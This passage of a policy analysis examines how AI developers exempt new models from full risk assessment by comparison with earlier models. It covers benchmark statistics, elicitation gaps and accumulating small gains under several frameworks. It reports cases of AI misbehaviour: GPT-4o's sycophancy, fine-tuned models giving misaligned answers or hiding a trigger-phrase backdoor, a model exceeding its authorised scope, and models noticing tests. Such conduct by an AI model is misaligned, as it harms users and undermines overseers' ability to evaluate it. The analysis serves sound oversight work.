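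More recent estimates are scarce. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) put the gain from early reasoning models at around 10x on science and mathematics benchmarks. The figure of 3x a year for all post-training, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also uses, comes from an informal estimate by Anthropic. Reasoning training produced more than two years of gains at that rate in one step, so a steady yearly rate is a poor basis for predicting progress over a particular six months.

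To measure the effect of post-training by experiment, researchers have to keep the pretrained model the same. METR (2024) compared several versions of GPT-4 on 195 practical tasks but left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different pretrained model, because it could not have told how much of any difference came from post-training. A company that compares this year's model with last year's usually has the same problem.

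### Turning time into a margin

Some rules set a limit in months instead of an amount of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, it grows by *g*^(*t*/12) in *t* months, so it reaches 4x after 12 × ln 4 / ln *g* months.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic gives an example where computation and algorithms each improve 3x a year, for a combined 9x. At that rate, a 4x lead takes about 7.6 months to build, and the gain over six months is 3x. Anthropic uses the example to explain what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed, which is part of its threshold for automated research. At double speed, the yearly gain would be 81x, a 4x lead would take less than four months, and the gain over six months would be 9x.

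Estimates of the real rate differ widely, mostly because estimates of algorithmic progress do. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of roughly 3x to 4x a year. Ho and colleagues have a central estimate of 6x, with a range of 1x to 50x. The table combines these with growth of 4.1x a year in training computation, which Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models.

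| Yearly gain from algorithms | Combined yearly gain | Months to reach 4x | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x (lowest estimate of Ho and colleagues) | 4.1x | 11.8 | 2.0x |
| 3x | 12x | 6.6 | 3.5x |
| 6x (their central estimate) | 25x | 5.2 | 5.0x |
| 50x (their highest) | 205x | 3.1 | 14x |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher figure for how fast the computation needed to match a level of ability falls once someone has reached it. This catch-up progress matters more for small, cheap models than for the most advanced ones. One reader argued in the comments that the figure is an overestimate, because developers tune later models more closely to benchmarks and benchmark questions leak into training data over time.

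METR's time horizon gives another way to convert months into progress. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need. To get the human times, METR hired programmers and timed them, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows about 2.8x (2^1.5) in six months, so a developer whose best model manages eight-hour tasks in January would have one that manages 23-hour tasks in July. By the conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted between their scale and METR's, a 2.8x longer horizon corresponds to a lead of roughly 5x in effective compute.

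According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A six-month limit therefore allowed about 4 points of progress in 2023 and more than 7 in 2025. Because a limit written in months allows a larger capability gain whenever progress speeds up, anyone who sets one has to guess how fast the field will move.

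### Comparing benchmark scores

Most current rules have dropped effective compute, so the comparison usually involves running both models on the same questions. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and the old model can answer 60% of questions of this kind while the new one can answer 65%. The company runs both models and applies the usual one-sided significance test at the 5% level. The improvement counts as significant only if two equally able models would show a gap at least as large as the measured one less than 5% of the time.

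If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.65 × 0.35/200) ≈ 4.8 points

If the measured gap between two models must exceed about 8 points to count as significant, the test will detect a true gap of 5 points only about one time in four. The other three times, the company can truthfully report "no significant difference" between models that do differ. Detecting the gap four times in five would take almost 1,200 questions per model.

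Comparing the two models' answers question by question makes the gap easier to detect. If the models disagree on 30 of the 200 questions and the new one is right on 20 of those, the standard error falls to about 2.7 points. The chance of detecting the gap rises to nearly 60%, which is still a poor basis for an exemption.

The invented company's 100-task test is worse. It exempts any model that scores below 65, and a model is dangerous if its true score is 70 or higher. A model with a true score of exactly 70 would still score below 65 about one time in nine by chance.

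Machine-learning researchers often mistake "no significant difference" for "no difference". *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that such a result is consistent both with two equal systems and with a test too small to tell them apart. The remedy is equivalence testing, which "inverts the burden of proof" (*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, 2026). The tester assumes that the difference is at least as large as some margin and needs data to reject that assumption.

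For an exemption, the company would proceed like this:

1. Before testing, it decides the largest gain it would accept, say 5 points.
2. It runs both models and calculates a confidence interval for the gap.
3. It claims the exemption only if the top of the interval is below 5 points.

Suppose the new model scores 1 point higher than the assessed one. With 200 questions, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +9, so the company cannot claim the exemption. With 2,000 questions, the interval narrows to about −1.5 to +3.5, which is enough for the company to claim it.

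The choice of method changes a company's incentives. If a rule exempts any model that shows no statistically significant improvement, a company is more likely to get the exemption by running fewer questions. If the rule requires an equivalence test instead, running fewer questions makes the exemption less likely, so the company has a reason to run more.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculated how many questions such a claim takes when the margin is 2 points, for models that developers have shrunk to run more cheaply. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, needs 2,164 questions. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, needs 749, but its main set has only 448. These are minimums, because the calculation assumes that the two models are equally accurate. Shrunken models give mostly the same answers as their originals, so comparing them takes fewer questions. For two models with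 unrelated answers, the same margin on GPQA would take about 10,000.

An equivalence test also needs a realistic margin of error. Under the EU code's test, a new model must score no higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. Without that margin, a model exactly as capable as the reference would pass a test with five benchmarks only about one time in 32. But a real gain can fall within a generous margin, so a company would have a much stronger case if it set the margin before seeing the scores.

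A test's set-up can matter as much as the number of questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested the same models with different scaffolds, the software that feeds a model its instructions and handles its answers. On BBQ, a test of social bias, a simple scaffold called ReAct changed the score by 0.2 points, well within the 2-point margin, while two more elaborate scaffolds changed it by about 7.6 and 8.3 points. Only 4 of the 12 comparisons met the standard for equivalence. ReAct's overall effect was statistically significant but too small to matter, the reverse of the mistake with the 200 questions.

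### Saturated tests and sudden jumps

A test saturates when models get nearly every question right. Ho and colleagues model a score as an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*c* − *d*))), where *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the difficulty of the test and *α* is how steeply the score rises. With *α* at 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores 73%. If the test is much easier, so that the first model is three units above the difficulty, the same improvement raises the score only from 95% to 98%.

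One unit is nearly two years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured, but on the easy test it is a gain of 3 points, which the invented company would exempt. On very hard tests, two models of quite different ability can both score zero. Errors in the questions also lower the highest possible score, so a model may be unable to score above 92% however capable it is.

One of the main measures of how long models can work by themselves has reached its limit. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A developer therefore cannot use those tasks to show that a new model is no more autonomous than a reference model at that level. Both could be measured at "at least 16 hours" even if one had a horizon of 20 hours and the other 60.

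Saturation hides gradual gains. Researchers also disagree about whether some abilities arrive suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. If dangerous abilities behave like this, a 4x step could take a model from useless to useful in one release, and a small lead on the quick tests would offer little reassurance.

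Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps in ability come mostly from how researchers score the tasks. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a job right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it finishes the job 11% of the time. At 90% it finishes 35% of the time, and at 95% it finishes 60%. Smooth improvement on each step therefore produces a steep rise in completed jobs.

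Smooth progress on single steps is only partly reassuring for an exemption. An attacker who wants a working weapon needs the whole job done, so the public's risk depends on success at whole jobs, which can still rise steeply. But if the underlying skill rises smoothly, a developer can measure single steps and forecast when whole jobs will start to succeed. Whether the developer's quick tests score partial progress therefore matters more than whether capabilities appear suddenly. A test that records only complete successes could show 0% for several releases in a row and then jump.

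### Errors that carry over from the reference model

If a company tests two models without a technique that would improve their scores, the measured gap is right only if the technique would have helped both equally. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more, for example from chain-of-thought prompting. Suppose the invented company tests Alder and Birch without chain-of-thought prompting, and they score 60 and 63. With it, Alder would gain 4 points and Birch 9, so the true scores are 64 and 72 and the true gap is 8 points instead of 3. Birch is past the danger line and should have had a full assessment.

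Uneven testing can make the capability gap look larger or smaller than it is. If the company tested the reference model badly and the new model well, it overstates the gap and orders an assessment it may not have needed. If it spent weeks finding the best prompts for the reference model and then reuses them on a new model that works better with different ones, it understates the gap. The second error is the dangerous one because it could exempt a model that needs a full assessment. It is likely when the comparison is a quick automated run that nobody adapts to the new model.

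Some of Anthropic's tests in 2024 left out techniques that can draw out more of a model's capability. Anthropic's review called the risk of substantial under-elicitation low, but an employee called the under-elicitation significant and relied instead on the model's distance from the thresholds. The employee's account fits the facts better, because estimates from 2023 put the gain from chain-of-thought prompting alone at more than 9x on many benchmarks, which exceeds the 6x buffer Anthropic was then supposed to keep. The 9x figure is probably too high, but even a third of it would have used up half the buffer.

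Distance from the threshold was a good answer for those models, but it is a weaker answer for models later compared with them. Suppose a test shows that a reference model is 6x below the threshold, but poor elicitation has hidden a factor of 3, so the true distance is 2x. A new model 3.9x ahead of the reference would be exempt under a 4x rule, even though it is at almost twice the threshold. The company would be relying on the same elicitation error for every model it compared with that reference.

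One remedy is to retest the reference model with the best current methods each time a new model is due for comparison. This takes little work for automated tests. If the reference model scores much higher than it did the first time, the company needs to review its earlier safety finding. Comparing the two models' scores alone would not have revealed this.

The first test can also allow for later improvements. METR (2024) recommends that developers measure what a model could do with plausible enhancements, because an attacker may fine-tune it or prompt it better than the testers did. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue for a safety buffer and point to Anthropic's 2023 approach. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and treated a warning line as crossed if the model passed half of the tasks. Low pass marks like these can make up for a good deal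 of weak elicitation, but they don't help when a model fails every attempt at a task because nobody gave it the right tool.

### Risk that capability scores do not show

**Propensity.** On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable. It praised bad ideas, encouraged angry users and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the results of automated tests and trials with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway.

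OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept it in check. The change did not make GPT-4o better at biology or hacking, so a capability comparison under the revised Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published ten days before the release, would have given no reason to stop it. The harm came from how the model responded to users, and ChatGPT had 500 million of them a week, according to OpenAI.

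A small amount of fine-tuning can produce a much worse change in behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and does not warn the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

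Two control experiments helped explain the result. A model trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did one trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance for a computer security class. The apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. It behaved normally without the phrase and gave misaligned answers about half the time with it.

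The researchers did this on purpose, and the effect varied between models, so it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning is likely to go wrong. But it does show that a small change can be enough, since six thousand examples are a tiny fraction of a training run. OpenAI's footnote on fine-tuned models makes an exception only for a significant gain in capability, and nothing about the insecure-code model would have suggested one. The model with the secret phrase would also have passed a test of its behaviour unless the testers happened to use the phrase.

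Comparing how often two models show a rare behaviour takes a lot of testing. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), if one model misbehaves on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, common safety benchmarks have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance requires about 3,700 prompts per model. According to the same paper, it is easier to show that one model's rate is below a fixed limit than to compare two models. For propensities, a fixed limit may therefore take less testing to check than a requirement that a model be no worse than one already assessed.

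Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The version number suggests a modest revision of GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI has not said how much more capable the new model was. OpenAI would probably have tested it anyway as a frontier model, but a company that looked only at the difference in capability would have had no reason to run the tests that found this behaviour.

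**Affordances.** A developer can add to a model's capabilities without changing the model itself. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, GPT-3.5 with an elaborate agent program solved more programming problems than GPT-4 with a simple prompt. In another, researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and had it plan and carry out chemical experiments. If a company tests Alder and Birch without tools and then releases only Birch with access to a laboratory robot, the two scores do not measure the difference the robot makes. The price of each answer also matters, since an attacker who can afford 1,000 attempts may succeed at tasks the model usually fails.

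**Safeguards.** Testers usually measure capability with the safeguards removed, so the scores don't reflect differences in safeguards. Suppose Alder and Birch get the same score, but Alder's filters let through 1% of requests for help with weapons and Birch's let through 10%. An attacker who keeps asking gets ten times as many answers from Birch.

A capability comparison can miss changes in how a model is used. If ten times as many people use a model, they will run into a rare fault about ten times as often. People may also start using it for something new. OpenAI wrote in its account of the GPT-4o update that it had not fully appreciated how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. That use had changed the risk from flattery before OpenAI updated the model.

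### Which rules look beyond capability

The EU code makes the broadest comparison, covering propensities, affordances and safeguards as well as scores. The two triggers in Anthropic's 2025 policy covered none of these.

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers significant changes in how the company offers a model, but its examples do not include a change in behaviour like the one in the GPT-4o update. After withdrawing that update, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when its numerical tests looked good, but it made that promise in a blog post, not in the framework.

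Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, a change in propensities can call for a separate analysis of an internal model but not of a public release. The company commits to reporting noteworthy changes from the safeguards described in its Risk Reports, but generally only in the next Risk Report, so the public could learn of a weakened safeguard up to six months after the change.

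## Can small increases add up without a full assessment?

Small increases can add up without a full assessment if the rule compares each release with the one before it. Suppose a developer exempts any model with up to 4x the effective compute of the previous release, and each new model has 1.5x as much. Every release is then exempt, but the tenth has 1.5^10, or about 58x, the effective compute of the last model that the developer assessed in full.

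With a fixed reference the developer measures every lead from the last fully assessed model, so the leads multiply until one passes 4x.

| Release | Total lead over the original model | Lead over a moving reference | Lead over a fixed reference | Full assessment with a fixed reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x | 1.5x | No |
| 2 | 2.25x | 1.5x | 2.25x | No |
| 3 | 3.4x | 1.5x | 3.4x | No |
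| 4 | 5.06x | 1.5x | 5.06x | Yes |
| 5 | 7.6x | 1.5x | 1.5x | No |
| 8 | 25.6x | 1.5x | 5.06x | Yes |
| 10 | 57.7x | 1.5x | 2.25x | No |

A fixed reference limits the unassessed gap but does not remove it. In the example, three of every four releases are exempt, and people may be using a model almost 4x as advanced as anything the developer has fully assessed. If each release is *s* times as advanced as the last and the margin is *M*, the first full assessment falls on release number ln *M* / ln *s*, rounded up. That is the fifteenth release with steps of 1.1x and the third with steps of 1.9x, but in both cases every exempt model is less than 4x as advanced as the reference.

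A moving reference would also let a developer avoid a full assessment by splitting up an improvement. A developer with a 5x improvement could release it as two models, each about 2.2x ahead of the last, and both would be exempt. With a fixed reference, the second would still need a full assessment.

### Anthropic's version 2 kept the gap bounded

Anthropic's policy from October 2024 to February 2026 combined a fixed reference with a six-month limit on post-training. The company used the exemption for Claude Opus 4.1, a revision of Claude Opus 4. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that the new model met neither of the policy's triggers for new evaluations relative to Opus 4. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway to track the model's progress and check its own safety assumptions.

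According to the blog post *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, this meant that the whole system card and testing process was optional. The tests were optional, but the card may not have been, because Anthropic's basic deployment standard included publishing model cards. Still, a card would not have needed new results when no new tests were due.

Because Opus 4.1 did not get a comprehensive assessment, it could not become the reference for later models, and Anthropic had to compare its next model with Opus 4 again. If Opus 4.1 was 1.5x ahead of Opus 4, a successor 3x ahead of Opus 4.1 would have been 4.5x ahead of Opus 4 and would have needed a comprehensive assessment.

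The six-month limit would usually be reached before the 4x compute threshold. Effective compute has to grow more than 16x a year to quadruple within six months, and Anthropic estimated growth from computation and algorithms together at about 12x a year. At that rate, a model would have 3.4x the effective compute of the last assessed model after six months. The compute threshold therefore mattered mainly for sudden jumps. Small increases in pretraining could add up to just under 4x, and post-training could add up to six months' worth, before an assessment was due. It was less certain how soon staff would notice that one was due, because Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely".

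### Version 3 depends on the quality of earlier analyses

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a public release needs its own analysis between Risk Reports if it is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks the company has publicly analysed. Suppose Anthropic treated a 4x increase as significant, and each release was a 1.5x increase over the last. If it published no risk analysis of the first three releases, the fourth would need one, because it would be about 5x the last analysed model. If it published an analysis with each release, no release would be significantly more capable than the last analysed model, so the requirement would never apply, but every release would already have an analysis. Small increases could therefore add up without a thorough analysis, though not indefinitely without any public one.

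So far Anthropic has done more than the trigger requires. In May 2026 it tested Claude Opus 4.8 for risks involving chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. It concluded in the model's *System Card* (2026) that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the model had unsurprisingly not set off the policy's triggers, since the stronger Claude Mythos already existed. Anthropic also evaluated Claude Sonnet 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July, although it judged that neither went beyond its best models.

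The value of these comparisons depends on the assessment of the stronger model. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of its system card, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic evaluated under version 3 and was significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. Anthropic still concluded that catastrophic risks were low, but it had to rely on judgement because the model reached the top of many tests. If that judgement was too optimistic, relying on a finding that Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview repeats the mistake.

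Testing the newer model separately helps only if the new tests can reveal an error in the old ones. The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* gives reasons to doubt that they can. The evaluators of Opus 4.8 were mostly models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The post also argues that the card underestimates how often the model recognises that it is being tested. It still calls the card thorough and honest about its limits, and concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

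GovAI objects more generally that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact from its reports. Anthropic answers that there are no well-established organisations for reviewing such reports, so it is treating outside review as an experiment. GovAI replies that Anthropic could encourage people to build these organisations by committing to work with them. Outside review matters when small increases add up, because a reviewer who looked at only one model in the sequence could find an error that would otherwise carry over into Anthropic's later comparisons.

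The Risk Reports limit how long gains can accumulate, because a release can wait no more than about seven months for a report. At the 9x yearly growth that Anthropic uses as an example, a series of small releases could gain about 3.6x in that time.

The comparison also leaves out who can use the reference model. Anthropic may compare a public release with any model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including one it offers to few customers or uses only internally. A model no more capable than its reference could then give millions of people access to an ability for the first time. Anthropic could identify this in the next Risk Report, but the trigger for an earlier analysis depends only on capability.

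### Can an exempt model be a reference under the EU code?

Samwald and colleagues require a safe reference model to have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", unless it was on the market before July 10, 2025. Suppose the invented company took Alder through this process, then exempted Birch from outside evaluation for weapons because it was similar to Alder. Can the company use Birch as the reference model for its next model, Elm?

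There is a reasonable argument that Birch went through the full process. The code requires that process before any model's release, and the company identified Birch's weapons risk, analysed it, judged it acceptable and sent the AI Office a report. The duty to use outside evaluators has an exception for similarly safe models, so the company followed the process when it relied on that exception. The duty also has an exception for companies that search early and find no qualified evaluators, and it would be odd to conclude that their models could never complete the process.

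The better reading is that an exempt model such as Birch cannot serve as a reference model. If a reference model loses its status, the company has to find a replacement or complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts of the full" process for the model that relied on it. This implies that Birch has not been through the whole process while it relies on the exemption. The code's purpose also supports this reading, because requiring a fully assessed reference would achieve little if exempt models could serve as references for one another. But the text does not expressly forbid this, and the Commission could settle the question with one sentence of guidance.

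The code allows "minor increases" without giving a number, so it matters which earlier model each new one is compared with. If 3 points on the company's test count as minor and each model is compared with the one before it, a chain of four exempt models could go from 60 to 72, past the danger line at 70. If each has to be compared with Alder, the fourth model's gain is 12 points, which would be hard to call minor. Even in a long chain, the company must assess every model itself, but there would be no outside evaluation.

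Models that predate the code can serve as references without a full assessment, but no new models can join them. If a company compares each new model with one from mid-2025, small increases can't add up, because the reference never becomes more capable. The company might try to improve an old model through further post-training and keep using it as a reference, but in comparisons the code treats each version as a separate model. A version finished in 2026 therefore came to market too late to serve as a reference without a full assessment.

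Gains can also accumulate across different risks. A reference model qualifies "with regard to a systemic risk", and Appendix 2 does not require the company to use the same one for every risk. Suppose Alder is good at biology and poor at hacking, and another assessed model, Fir, is good at hacking and poor at biology. A new model that matches Alder in biology and Fir in hacking could qualify as similarly safe on both risks, although nobody has assessed a model with both abilities. An attacker who needs to break into a laboratory's ordering system and then choose what to order would find the new model more useful than Alder or Fir. The company is most likely to notice this problem when it judges the overall risk, which it must do in addition to judging each risk separately.

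### Rules with other starting points

Small increases adding up is less of a problem under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because its preset warning scores do not change when OpenAI releases a new model. If OpenAI runs the tests, a series of small gains will eventually reach those scores. However, the framework's example of an update with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability does not specify which earlier version the increase is measured from.

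Under its later governance framework, OpenAI decides whether to update a report based on whether capabilities have materially changed since the last update. If it doesn't update the report in January because the change is small, it has to add that change to any later ones when it decides again in July.

California's law leaves the definition of "substantially modified" to the developer, who could measure changes from either the previous version or the last version with a transparency report. A series of small changes adds up only if the developer measures from the last version with a report.

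### Cases that a fixed reference misses

If a reference model has four-fifths of the effective compute needed to reach a threshold, a 1.25x increase reaches it, well within the 4x margin. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's staff had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, and they left headroom in case customers fine-tuned the model, or thieves improved it, in the months after testing. Those precautions would often have ruled out a very small gap, but Anthropic did not have to show that the gap was larger than the 4x its next models could gain.

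Anthropic faced a case of this kind in June 2026, when it judged that its model had not crossed the threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A slightly better successor could cross the threshold without being "significantly more capable".

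In July, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. An overall comparison is weak evidence this close to a threshold, but Anthropic also evaluated Opus 5 under its policy, so it did not rely on the comparison alone. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less capable than Opus 5.5 on "most" of its tests. This is a lower standard than the EU code's, which allows only minor increases in any relevant score.

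The threshold can change as well as the reference model. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons on May 26, 2026, saying that the new version better tracked the threat it was concerned about. An analysis that placed a model comfortably below the old threshold does not show how far the model is from the new one, so Anthropic would need to check again before using that model as a reference.

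Steady progress may also never cross a threshold based on speed. One test for automated AI research in version 3.4 is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because of automation. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if the pace stayed constant, even if progress without AI tools would have been much slower, because the threshold should capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement. At a constant 9x a year, a developer's models would be 81x ahead after two years without meeting this test. The threshold's other test is whether the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. That test doesn't depend on speed, so continued gains would eventually cross the threshold.

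Under version 2.2, a model could be 3.9x ahead in pretraining and have five months of post-training without meeting either trigger. At Anthropic's estimate of 3x a year for post-training, the combined lead would be about 6.2x. The lead could be larger if post-training gains came suddenly rather than at a steady rate. According to the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier, early reasoning training gave a gain of around 10x on some science and mathematics tests. Combined with a 3.9x lead in pretraining, a gain of that size would put the model about 39x ahead on such tests. If the gain came in the first few months, neither trigger would be met, and only the Responsible Scaling Officer's discretion could have led to an assessment before the six months were up.

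Small increases can add up through updates that nobody counts as releases. Suppose the company gives Alder web access in March, doubles the computation it spends on each answer in May and adds a memory of past conversations in June, all without renaming it or announcing a new model. Each change may be too small to matter, but together they let Alder carry out week-long projects that it could not attempt in January.

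Under the EU code the three changes should count together, because the company's justification for accepting Alder's risks dates from its last Model Report. But someone has to look at them together. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and explain in their frameworks, such as after a set amount of time or a change in tools. If the company based its trigger points only on training computation, none of Alder's three changes would prompt a test. The six-monthly report would cover the changes if Alder were among the company's most capable models. For a weaker model, the regular check is a yearly review of whether the framework is still adequate and the company has followed it, which may not include retesting each model.

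Anthropic's six-month trigger in version 2.2 would eventually have covered such changes. Version 3.4's trigger for public releases applies when Anthropic "publicly deploy[s] a model", and it is unclear whether adding tools to an existing model counts. The next Risk Report should cover these changes either way.

Changes in behaviour can accumulate in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". If the next four Sonnet models were each rated very low but slightly higher than the last, a reader could not tell from the ratings how much the risk had grown. Anthropic would have to compare all of them with the same earlier model, or publish a limit that the risk must not exceed.

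### Remedies and what they cost

The work each remedy requires depends on how often a developer releases models. The table assumes six releases a year, each 1.5x ahead of the last, and 20 working days for a full assessment. Six such steps compound to about 11x a year, close to the lower estimates of how fast AI is improving.

| Rule | Full assessments a year | Working days a year | Largest exempt lead |
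|---|---|---|---|
| Assess every release | 6 | 120 | None |
| Fixed reference, 4x margin | 1.5 | 30 | 3.4x |
| Fixed reference, 4x margin, six-month expiry | 2 | 40 | 2.25x |
| Fixed reference, 2x margin | 3 | 60 | 1.5x |
| Moving reference, 4x margin | 0 | 0 | No limit |
| Moving reference, one release in five chosen at random | 1.2 on average | 24 | No limit |

Using a fixed reference model is the least resource-intensive way to put a limit on measured gains. The developer has to keep the old model available and retest it as elicitation improves, which takes some computation and staff time. It also has to replace tests once both models score near the top. Both are small tasks compared with a month of expert testing.

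A developer can also compare every new model to the same fixed reference. Anthropic did this when it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. Once models pass a fixed reference, every later one needs a report, so the work grows with the number of releases. The promise covers only frontier models, so a smaller model that later overtook Opus 4.5 might not need a report. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) at first described the promise as covering "all future models" above that level, then corrected this to "all future frontier models" to match the original.

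**An expiry date** makes a full assessment lapse after a set period, regardless of the model's scores. It is the only remedy on this list sure to cover gains nobody has measured, including those from better prompting by users and tools built by other companies. In the example, it adds ten working days a year. The burden is greater for a developer whose models barely change, because the repeated assessment would probably find nothing new. A short period also encourages rushed testing, as Anthropic found. The Risk Reports in version 3 work as a partial expiry date.

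A running total would combine all the changes since the last full assessment, whether they came from pretraining, post-training or new tools. Gains of 2.5x from pretraining and 1.8x from post-training would multiply to 4.5x, so the model would need a full assessment under a 4x rule. Changes are hard to convert to a common unit because gains overlap and some tools have no equivalent in training computation. A developer could avoid much of this difficulty by testing the finished product, with all its tools, against the fixed reference. It would need a written log only for changes that the tests can't measure, such as weaker filters or cheaper answers. The EU code already requires part of this log. A Model Report must explain how the model differs from the company's others on the market, and an updated report must list what has changed.

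**Smaller margins near thresholds** would address the case where the reference model is already close to a dangerous level of capability. One possible rule sets the margin at the square root of the reference's estimated distance to the threshold. A reference 16x below the threshold would have a margin of 4x, one 4x below would have 2x, and one 2x below would have about 1.4x. In the last case, a release 1.5x ahead of the reference would need a full assessment. If the estimate is right, an exempt model always stays below the threshold.

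The estimate of the distance is the weak point, as it was with Anthropic's 6x buffer. At a distance of 16x, the rule works even if the developer has overestimated the distance by a factor of almost 4, but at 2x it fails if the error is more than 1.4x. The rule is also most burdensome when a developer has the most to lose from admitting how close its model is to the threshold. According to GovAI, Anthropic's old policy had that flaw, because announcing that a model had reached a higher threshold could mean costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to announce it. A cautious version would let outsiders estimate the distance, or assume a short distance whenever the developer can't rule one out.

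**Random full assessments** would cover some of the exempt releases. If each had a one-in-five chance of selection, four in a row would all escape assessment 41% of the time, and ten in a row about 11% of the time. This protects less well than a fixed reference, so random checks work better as an addition to one than as a replacement. They also show how often the exemption is wrong, whereas triggered assessments provide no evidence about models below the margin because they examine only those that have passed it.

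A single developer would be slow to learn how often its exemptions are wrong. Ten random assessments that found no problem would still be consistent with an error rate of about one in four, and at 1.2 assessments a year, ten would take more than eight years. Several developers could learn sooner by pooling their results. The closest existing practice is OpenAI's plan to check its quick tests with periodic deep dives, but OpenAI chooses when to do the deep dives. In a random scheme, someone outside the release team would have to make the draw after the developer had claimed the exemption, because a company that knew in advance which models would not be drawn could save its doubtful claims for those.

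## What happened when other industries approved products by comparison with earlier ones?

Regulators of medical devices, drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants all let companies skip some scrutiny when a product is close enough to one already accepted. This practice let a hip implant with a high failure rate reach patients without a clinical trial. Reviewers of the Boeing 737 MAX found that it worked for individual changes but missed their combined effect. The drug and nuclear cases are more useful for finding remedies, because people in both fields have worked out ways to stop small changes from adding up.

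### Medical devices

Most medium-risk medical devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), in which the company shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called a predicate. Riskier devices normally need premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. A predicate may itself have reached the market through 510(k), so a chain of comparisons can run back for decades without anyone testing safety directly.

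In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced one such chain for the ASR, a hip implant made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, and found 95 different devices in its ancestry. They wrote that many predicates had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that surgeons had stopped using some of them because of poor results. A company could also claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices, so it could combine features that no earlier device had combined, like the model in the last section that matched one reference in biology and another in hacking.

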